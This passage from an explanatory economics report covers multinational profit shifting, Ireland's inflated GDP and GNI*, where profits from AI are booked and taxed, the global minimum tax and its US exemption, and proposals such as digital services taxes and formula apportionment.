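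Tax losses can also fall without any reduction in shifting. The profit that companies moved out of the United States rose from $143 billion in 2015 to $176 billion in 2023. At each year's federal tax rate, the tax lost on that profit fell from about $50 billion to about $37 billion. Britain raised its tax rate by 5 percentage points over the same years, and its tax losses rose from 18% to 23% of corporate tax revenue.

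### Disputes over the size

Critics have argued that researchers count some profits twice. Suppose a French company earns €10 million and belongs to a Dutch holding company, which belongs to an American group. The Dutch company may also record the €10 million as income from owning the French one, so adding the two companies' profits gives €20 million, half of it in a tax haven. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, found that this error had inflated influential estimates based on American data. The Tuck School of Business' *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting* describes the overstatement as vast. In a later version, Blouin and Robinson focus on measuring each country's profits correctly, and add that some accounting methods assign profits to the wrong country.

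Tørsløv and colleagues reply that their figures exclude income from owning other companies, so they do not count the same profit twice. That is convincing for their own estimates. Guvenen and colleagues also avoid double counting, but their surveys record the profits of a chain of companies in the country of the first foreign company in the chain, so a profit earned in Germany can appear as Dutch. Their total for the United States is therefore more reliable than their list of the countries where companies booked the profit.

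Foreign-owned companies in havens may really be more profitable than local ones, because they use more machinery, do more research, or are larger and better run. Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in machinery could explain at most a tenth of the gap in profits. Research is an unlikely explanation because only 8% of the research staff in American companies' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014. Allowing for the advantages of size, foreign ownership and higher productivity lowers their estimate of profits shifted in 2015 from $616 billion to $506 billion. Changing all the doubtful assumptions at once gives a range of 22% to 43% of foreign profits shifted, around a central estimate of 36%.

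Studies of individual companies usually find less profit shifting than studies of whole countries. When a country raises its tax rate by one percentage point, company studies estimate that reported profit falls by a little over 1%, while country studies estimate a fall of 2.5% to 5.2%. Bilicka and colleagues use British tax returns to explain most of this difference. Company studies usually leave out firms that report no taxable profit, but some of those firms have moved all of their profit elsewhere. Including firms with no taxable profit raises the estimated response from 1.3% to 2.4%.

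Company databases also miss many subsidiaries. Tørsløv and colleagues found that Orbis, a widely used database, included only €2 billion of the €55 billion Apple earned worldwide in 2016.

*Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (Ferrari, Laffitte and colleagues, 2024) uses income from foreign investment to estimate that companies shifted 33% of multinational profits in 2017. Gidron and colleagues, using a different method, calculate 34% for that year. But the first estimate amounts to $350 billion and the second to $732 billion, because the studies start from very different totals for multinational profits. The share is therefore better established than the dollar amount or the tax loss.

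The Center for Global Development's *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations* warns that readers may mistake the share of profits shifted for the extra tax that governments could collect. The 34% is a share only of the profits that companies report outside their home country, and equals about 6% of all corporate profits. Governments could not collect all of the $267 billion either, because some countries already tax part of the profits that their companies report in havens, and stricter rules might lead companies to move factories and offices instead of shifting profits.

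The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objects that much of what these studies call shifting is ordinary tax competition between European countries, several of which offer patent boxes, or lower tax rates on income from patents and similar assets. This objection concerns whether the practice is wrong. A profit that moves from Germany to the Netherlands to benefit from a lower rate still drops out of German GDP.

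Often a profit has no single correct location. Suppose an American company's software engineers work in California, its French subsidiary sells their product, and a company in Bermuda owns the rights and collects most of the income. Guvenen and colleagues would assign most of the Bermuda profit to the United States, where the engineers are. Tørsløv and colleagues would assign some of it to France, where the customers are. For 2015 the two methods give similar totals for the United States, $157 billion and $143 billion, but the choice of method could matter much more for France and Germany.

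### What reached Irish residents

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that GDP had grown 26.3% in 2015, compared with the 7.8% economists had expected. The CSO's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) called the increase unprecedented among OECD countries and defended the figure as a correct application of international rules.

The main cause was a change in tax rules. Under the "Double Irish" arrangement, a multinational's Irish subsidiary collected profits and sent most of them as royalties to a patent-owning company in a place such as the British Virgin Islands. Ireland began to close this loophole in 2015, and companies moved the patents to Ireland, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. Irish GDP had excluded the royalties because they counted as imports. Once the Irish subsidiary owned the patents, it stopped paying the royalties, and the income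 counted toward GDP. Goods that factories abroad made for Irish-based companies also raised GDP, as did aircraft that leasing companies registered in Ireland. The Irish government told parliament that these factors had no direct effect on its citizens' jobs and wealth, according to Oireachtas (2016).

The statisticians had measured Irish GDP correctly. The OECD (2016) pointed out that it would have risen just as much if an independent Irish company had bought the patents and used them in production. The profits would then have belonged to that company, but in this case they belonged to foreign shareholders.

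GNI should exclude profits that belong to foreigners. But Ireland's gross national product, which is almost the same as GNI, also rose by 18.7%, according to Fora's *The second-best eurozone economy grew 5% in 2015*. One reason is that patents lose value as they age. GNI is a gross measure, so it does not subtract this loss, while the profits that leave the country are calculated after subtracting it.

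Suppose foreign-owned patents bring in €30 billion in Ireland in a year and lose €10 billion of their value over that year. That leaves €20 billion in profit, of which Ireland takes €2.5 billion in tax and the foreign owners receive €17.5 billion. Irish GDP rises by €30 billion and GNI by €12.5 billion, but residents are only €2.5 billion better off.

The CSO therefore publishes modified gross national income (GNI*), which subtracts the loss of value on foreign-owned patents and on leased aircraft. It also subtracts the undistributed profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland while their shareholders remain abroad. FitzGerald (2015) identified these companies and aircraft leasing as sources of distortion before the 2015 figures came out.

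In 2025 Ireland's GDP was €607 billion at constant prices, its GNI €432 billion and its GNI* €337 billion, according to the CSO. The Irish economy was a little over half as large measured by GNI* as by GDP. The CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* reports that GDP grew 8.0% that year and GNI* 4.7%. GDP grew faster because output in the industries that multinationals dominate grew 14.5%.

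Irish residents do benefit somewhat from the profits that pass through the country. Foreign companies employ people there, and Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that shifted profits accounted for more than half of Ireland's corporate tax revenue in 2015. That money pays for public services, but it depends on decisions companies make elsewhere, and Ireland's GDP can fall as suddenly as it rose. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 13% lower than a year earlier, according to AJ Bell's *Irish first-quarter economic slide less harsh than estimated* (2026). Modified domestic demand, which measures domestic spending without the multinationals' distortions, grew 0.3% that quarter.

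## Where will the profits from AI be booked and taxed?

The profits that inflate Ireland's GDP come mostly from medicines, phones, office software and ordinary cloud services. By late 2026 AI had produced very large profits for only a few companies. Nvidia, the clearest example, keeps its intellectual property in the United States. But legal ownership of AI models is easy to move between countries, so the pattern could change once the companies that sell AI services become profitable.

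### Which companies earn the profits

Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on sales of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Data-centre products made up 93% of sales, so nearly all of the profit comes from the AI boom. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

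Timing explains part of the contrast. When a cloud company buys $100 of Nvidia's products, Nvidia records a gross profit of about $75 at once, while the buyer spreads the $100 cost over the years it expects to use them. Developers also pay now to train models that they hope to sell later. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Need to Reboot* that many companies in the industry expect most of their AI profit in the future. If AI services sell well, more of the profit will go to cloud companies and developers. Otherwise, Nvidia will keep what it has earned and its customers will bear the losses.

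Cloud companies are very profitable, but it is hard to tell how much of their profit comes from AI. Microsoft made an operating profit of $155 billion in the year to June 2026. The division that sells Office and other work software earned 54% of it, and the division that includes Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, earned 37%. Microsoft (2026) reported that Azure's revenue had passed $100 billion and that customers paid for more than 30 million subscriptions to Copilot, its AI assistant. These figures measure sales and use, not profit, and Azure also runs ordinary websites and databases. The cloud division's direct costs rose 44% over the year while its sales rose 30%, probably because AI equipment is expensive.

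Microsoft also profits from AI as an investor. Microsoft (2026) reported a net profit of $38.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or $30.9 billion without the effect of its stake in OpenAI. Most of the $7.6 billion difference was an accounting gain from a change in the ownership structure of OpenAI, which was itself losing money.

### Where companies book the profits

Microsoft booked more than 80% of its foreign profit of about $62 billion in Ireland in the year to June 2026, according to *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland* (Setser and Weilandt, 2026). It paid $6.5 billion in tax to Ireland that year and $6.2 billion to the US federal government. Microsoft's *Report on Corporate Income Tax Information*, which European Union law requires, gives more detail for the previous year.

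| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Profit before tax | Employees | Profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | $47.1 billion | 6,654 | $7.1 million |
| Germany | $0.66 billion | 3,471 | $0.19 million |
| France | $0.49 billion | 2,568 | $0.19 million |
| Whole company | $123.6 billion | 228,195 | $0.54 million |

Ireland had 3% of Microsoft's staff and 38% of its profit. The Irish business does real work, but that is unlikely to explain why its profit per employee was 37 times Germany's. The gap arises because Microsoft's Irish companies own rights to its products and collect the income from them.

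AI can account for only a minority of Microsoft's Irish profit, which was about $50 billion in 2026. If that profit was split among divisions in the same way as Microsoft's worldwide profit, roughly $18 billion came from the cloud division, and only part of that came from AI. Copilot would add some profit from the Office division.

The same is true of Ireland's tax revenue as a whole. *Who pays Irish corporate tax?* (2026), from the Democracy Challenged project at University College Dublin, examined the accounts of 100 large American technology, drug and medical equipment companies. A new US accounting rule requires companies to name each country that receives at least 5% of their tax payments. Thirty-five of the 100 named Ireland, and together they paid it $22.5 billion, close to three-fifths of its corporate tax revenue. The drug maker Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple paid 80% of the $22.5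 billion.

Setser and Weilandt report that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Nvidia moved their intellectual property back to the United States a few years ago. Alphabet did not name Ireland in its accounts, so it can have paid at most $1.1 billion in tax there. If Nvidia keeps ownership of its designs in the United States, most of the profit from the AI boom so far will count toward both American GDP and the American tax base.

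Developers still have to decide where to keep rights that may become extremely valuable. As with other software, moving the rights is cheapest before a product earns much. FACT Coalition's *Ireland, AI and Microsoft's Vanishing Tax Bill* warns that AI profits will be especially easy to shift. But investors already value the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a tax authority could cite those valuations if a developer sold its models to a foreign subsidiary for very little.

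### How the global minimum tax works

Over 135 countries and territories joined a plan in October 2021 to update international tax rules, according to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*. The plan's main result so far is the global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, which covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) explains that a group should pay at least 15% tax on its profit in every country where it operates.

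Suppose a group books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $50 million, which is $100 million short of the minimum. Governments can collect the missing $100 million in this order:

1. The country where the group booked the profit can charge a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can collect the money.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the amount, using their shares of its staff and equipment.

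The full calculation exempts a modest return on local wages and equipment, so the bill is usually somewhat smaller.

A low-tax country gains nothing by refusing to charge the top-up tax, because another government can collect it. Most of the money can therefore go to the places that attracted the profit. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. The minimum tax makes profit shifting less rewarding, but it doesn't return the revenue to the countries that lost it.

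Microsoft's tax saving in Ireland shows how much incentive remains to book profits there. ITEP, an American research group, estimates the saving at $4.3 billion in the latest year, which is about $50 billion of profit multiplied by the 8.5-point gap between the American rate of 21% and Ireland's ordinary rate of 12.5%. The FACT Coalition puts it at $3.5 billion because it counts other Irish items that added to the tax bill. If the Irish rate were exactly 15%, the gap would be 6 points and the saving $3 billion. Neither group subtracts the tax that the United States charges on foreign profits.

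### The exemption for American groups

On 5 January 2026, the countries that negotiate these rules through the OECD agreed to exempt groups headquartered in the United States from the second and third steps. The G7 had accepted the idea in June 2025, after Congress dropped a "revenge tax" on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. The stated reason for the exemption is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits firmly enough, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

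The exemption applies from 1 January 2026, so American groups must still follow the ordinary rules for 2024 and 2025 (DLA Piper, 2026). It does not cover the American subsidiaries of foreign groups. According to A&O Shearman, it also does not cover domestic top-up taxes, so Ireland can still charge Microsoft 15%. Only the United States qualifies so far, but other countries may apply. The negotiating countries will review the arrangement by 2029.

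The agreement therefore changes little if the low-tax country charges its own top-up tax, but much more if it does not. In the second case, a German group with untaxed profit in that country would owe Germany 15% of it, while an American group would owe only the tax due under American law.

KPMG's *OECD* (2026) summarises the OECD's argument that the deal protects the first right of all countries, particularly developing ones, to tax income generated there. This helps a country where a group books profit, but does little for one whose customers pay a company abroad, because the minimum tax depends on where profit is booked, not where sales are made.

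### How the United States taxes foreign profits

Congress changed US tax rules in its 2025 budget law, and in August 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations for parts of them, according to Law360's *Treasury Floats Foreign Income Rules After Budget Bill*. From 2026, a company that keeps its intellectual property at home pays about 14%, instead of 21%, on qualifying profit from foreign customers. If a foreign subsidiary owns the property, the United States taxes the profit at 12.6% and subtracts 90% of the foreign tax paid.

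| Where the company holds the rights | Foreign tax on $100 of profit | US federal tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| Ireland, taxed at 15% | $15.00 | $0 | $15.00 |
| A country with no tax and no top-up | $0 | $12.60 | $12.60 |

In the Irish case, 90% of the foreign tax is $13.50, more than the $12.60 the United States would charge, so no American tax is due. Keeping the rights at home now costs slightly less than keeping them in Ireland at 15%. That favours the choice Alphabet and Nvidia made under earlier rates. Companies may still prefer Ireland because it allows deductions for intellectual property bought from within their own group, which can substantially lower the actual Irish rate.

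Microsoft uses both systems. According to ITEP, the American deduction for foreign sales saved it $600 million in the latest year. At the rates then in force, that implies about $8 billion of qualifying profit in the United States, a sixth of what it booked in Ireland.

The American tax on foreign subsidiaries has another weakness, which the table does not show. It applies to a company's combined foreign profits, whereas the global minimum tax applies country by country. Suppose a company earns $100 in Germany, where it pays $30 in tax, and books $100 in a country with no tax. The United States would charge $25.20 on the combined $200, but it credits 90% of the German tax, or $27, so the company owes nothing more. Under the global minimum tax, the company would owe $15 on the untaxed $100. The exemption of American groups from the global minimum tax therefore matters most for companies that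 also pay high taxes elsewhere.

Bringing profits home raises little American tax revenue while companies are building data centres, because the 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately. According to the FACT Coalition, Microsoft owed current federal tax of about 2.5% on more than $100 billion of American profit. The rates for Google, Meta and Amazon were 8.0%, 3.5% and 1.4%. Much of the tax is only delayed, because a company that deducts the full cost of a chip today cannot deduct it again later. Microsoft recorded a further $12.8 billion of deferred federal tax, which brings its total to about 15% of its American profit.

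The effect on the Treasury is still large during a boom. A cloud company that buys $100 of chips saves $21 in tax that year. Nvidia makes an operating profit of about $67 on the sale, and the tax on that at 21% is $14. The government loses more from the buyer than it gains from the seller until the data centres earn taxable profits.

### Digital services taxes

Several governments have taxed the revenue of large digital companies without waiting for new rules on profits. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, and Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020. These digital services taxes apply to sales linked to local users, so a company pays even if it books the profit elsewhere. Governments designed them mainly for online advertising, marketplaces, search and social media, so many AI subscriptions probably fall outside them.

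Taxing revenue is simple, but the burden varies widely with the profit margin. A 3% tax on revenue takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and less than a twentieth of Nvidia's. A company that is losing money, like OpenAI, would still have to pay the tax and would probably try to pass it on to customers through higher prices.

The tax is also divisive. American governments have treated it as an attack on American companies, and Ireland opposed an EU-wide version in late November 2026, according to Democracy Challenged. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the countries that set tax policy through the OECD had asked it a month earlier for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy.

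### What a country that buys AI has at stake

Most countries will buy far more AI than they sell. Suppose companies in one of them spend 1% of GDP a year on foreign AI services and save 3% of GDP in other costs. Their savings depend on how widely they adopt AI. The suppliers' profit margin is 30% at first, and the country's corporate tax rate is 25%. In the second column, the suppliers raise their total charge to 2.5% of GDP while their costs stay the same.

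| % of the buying country's GDP | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from using AI | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Payment to foreign suppliers | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Users' gain** | **2.0** | **0.5** |
| Suppliers' costs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Suppliers' profit | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| **Tax at stake, at 25%** | **0.075** | **0.45** |

At the low price, the users' gain is 27 times as large as the tax the country would collect if it could tax all of the suppliers' profit from its customers. At the high price, that tax would be six times larger, but the users have lost 1.5% of GDP, and taxing all of that profit would recover only a quarter of the loss.

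The price rise also shrinks the country's existing tax base. If the users' gain shows up as profit at local companies, a 25% tax on it raises 0.5% of GDP at the low price and 0.125% at the high one. This loss of 0.375% of GDP equals the increase in the tax at stake abroad. Total profit has not changed, but most of it has moved to companies that the country may be unable to tax.

A buying country therefore gains more from competition between AI suppliers than from a larger share of the tax on their profits, as long as competition keeps prices near the low case. Taxing rights become important if a few suppliers can charge most of what AI is worth. The 30% margin is only an illustration. Developers that make losses have no profit to tax. Nvidia's margin is much higher, but it sells its chips mostly to cloud companies, not to the final users.

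### Should governments change the rules?

Michael Plowgian and colleagues, tax advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, think existing tax rules can handle AI. They compare AI services with other software that customers use over the internet. A country can normally tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or an agent who regularly concludes contracts. An AI agent that books a holiday for a customer is not a legal person, so it does not create a permanent establishment.

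A local data centre pays tax, but on a limited profit. Under the usual method, the subsidiary that runs it earns a markup on its costs. If the subsidiary spends $500 million a year and earns a markup of 8%, its profit is $40 million, even if the AI running on its computers earns the group $300 million. Plowgian and colleagues justify this by noting that other parts of the group usually own the software, choose the site and bear the risk that nobody will use the capacity. A large data centre may need only a little over 50 permanent staff. More expensive AI chips would raise the subsidiary's profit only because the same markup would apply to higher costs.

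They also reject proposals to treat AI agents as taxable presences. Governments would have to decide what counts as an agent, where it is, how much it earns, and whether to tax the developer, the cloud company or the business using it. A robot tax has similar problems, since even a coffee machine does work that a person once did. These are strong objections to new taxes on AI itself. Their claim that existing rules generally tax income where productive activity takes place is harder to accept. It fits Nvidia fairly well, but Microsoft books 38% of its profit in a country with 3% of its staff.

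Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, agree that taxes aimed at AI are a poor idea because people ultimately bear them, but they want tax policy to capture the unusually high profits of the digital era. These profits are rents, meaning returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. If a company invests $100 billion, needs a 10% return and earns $30 billion, its rent is $20 billion. A tax on that $20 billion leaves the investment worth making, whereas a tax on computing could stop a useful service that barely covers its costs.

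The IMF had earlier advised against taxing investment in AI and suggested that governments consider taxes on excess profits, according to the Irish Examiner article *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*. In an article for Brookings, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish taxing AI services that people consume from taxing AI that companies use to produce something else. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu also opposes special AI taxes and prefers a shift towards taxing consumption.

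Letting companies deduct equipment immediately already moves the American system some way towards a tax on rents. The government in effect pays 21% of the cost of a data centre and later receives 21% of what it earns, so an investment with only a normal return brings in little or no tax over its life. A highly profitable one brings in a lot, provided the profits are still booked in the United States. Taxing rents does not determine which government should collect the tax.

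Supporters of new taxes reply that corporate tax is too weak to rely on. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, says it already fails for large multinationals. The United States expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, so a large shift of income from workers to companies would leave a gap in tax revenue. Early evidence shows little effect of AI on total employment, so the gap is more a risk to prepare for than a present shortage.

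The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the most profitable multinationals. It would raise the global minimum rate from 15% to perhaps 25%, which by its very rough estimate would bring in at least $400 billion more a year. It would also strengthen Pillar One, the stalled half of the OECD plan. Pillar One would let customers' countries tax a quarter of large groups' profit above a 10% margin, and the paper suggests raising that share to as much as half.

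A higher minimum tax would mainly benefit the countries where companies book profits or have their headquarters, and American groups would remain exempt from most of it. A larger Pillar One share would benefit the countries where customers are. The Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies might split themselves up to escape higher rates, and that the United States has blocked much less ambitious plans. It presents its proposal as a long-term strategy in case AI concentrates profits far more than it has so far.

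The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, wants to replace transfer pricing altogether. In the draft study *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world*, Schultz and Cobham propose treating each multinational as one business and dividing its worldwide profit using a formula based on where its staff, sales and assets are. Allocating Microsoft's profit for the year to June 2025 by staff alone would give Germany $1.9 billion instead of $0.66 billion, and Ireland $3.6 billion instead of $47.1 billion.

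Schultz and Cobham estimate that such a system would have raised $300 billion to more than $500 billion a year between 2016 and 2022. Rich countries would collect about 21% more tax from multinationals, while low-income countries would collect more than five times what they do now, though they now collect very little. Counting sales where the customers are, instead of where the seller is, raises the low-income countries' gain by more than 40%. Tax havens would lose revenue, as would some countries whose own multinationals report an unusually large share of their profits at home.

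These estimates divide past profits among countries and do not account for how companies would respond. A formula that includes staff gives companies a reason to move jobs to low-tax countries, and two countries using different formulas could tax the same profit twice. But a formula would make contracts between subsidiaries matter much less, which is an advantage when the product is as easy to move as an AI model.

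The hypothetical buying country would collect quite different amounts under these systems. The table assumes that the supplier has no staff or equipment in that country and earns the same profit margin everywhere.

| Tax collected, % of GDP | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 0 | 0 |
| 3% digital services tax that covers AI | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| Pillar One, a quarter of profit above a 10% margin | 0.013 | 0.097 |
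| Pillar One with a share of one half | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| Formula based half on sales and half on staff | 0.038 | 0.23 |
| Right to tax all profit from local customers | 0.075 | 0.45 |

A digital services tax raises more than Pillar One when AI is cheap, and less when suppliers earn very high margins. The formula raises more than either in both cases, but it needs the widest agreement. Countries are negotiating a United Nations tax convention that could move towards the formula. In August 2026, some supported requiring countries to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match the convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. The United States, home to Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, left the negotiations in February 2025.
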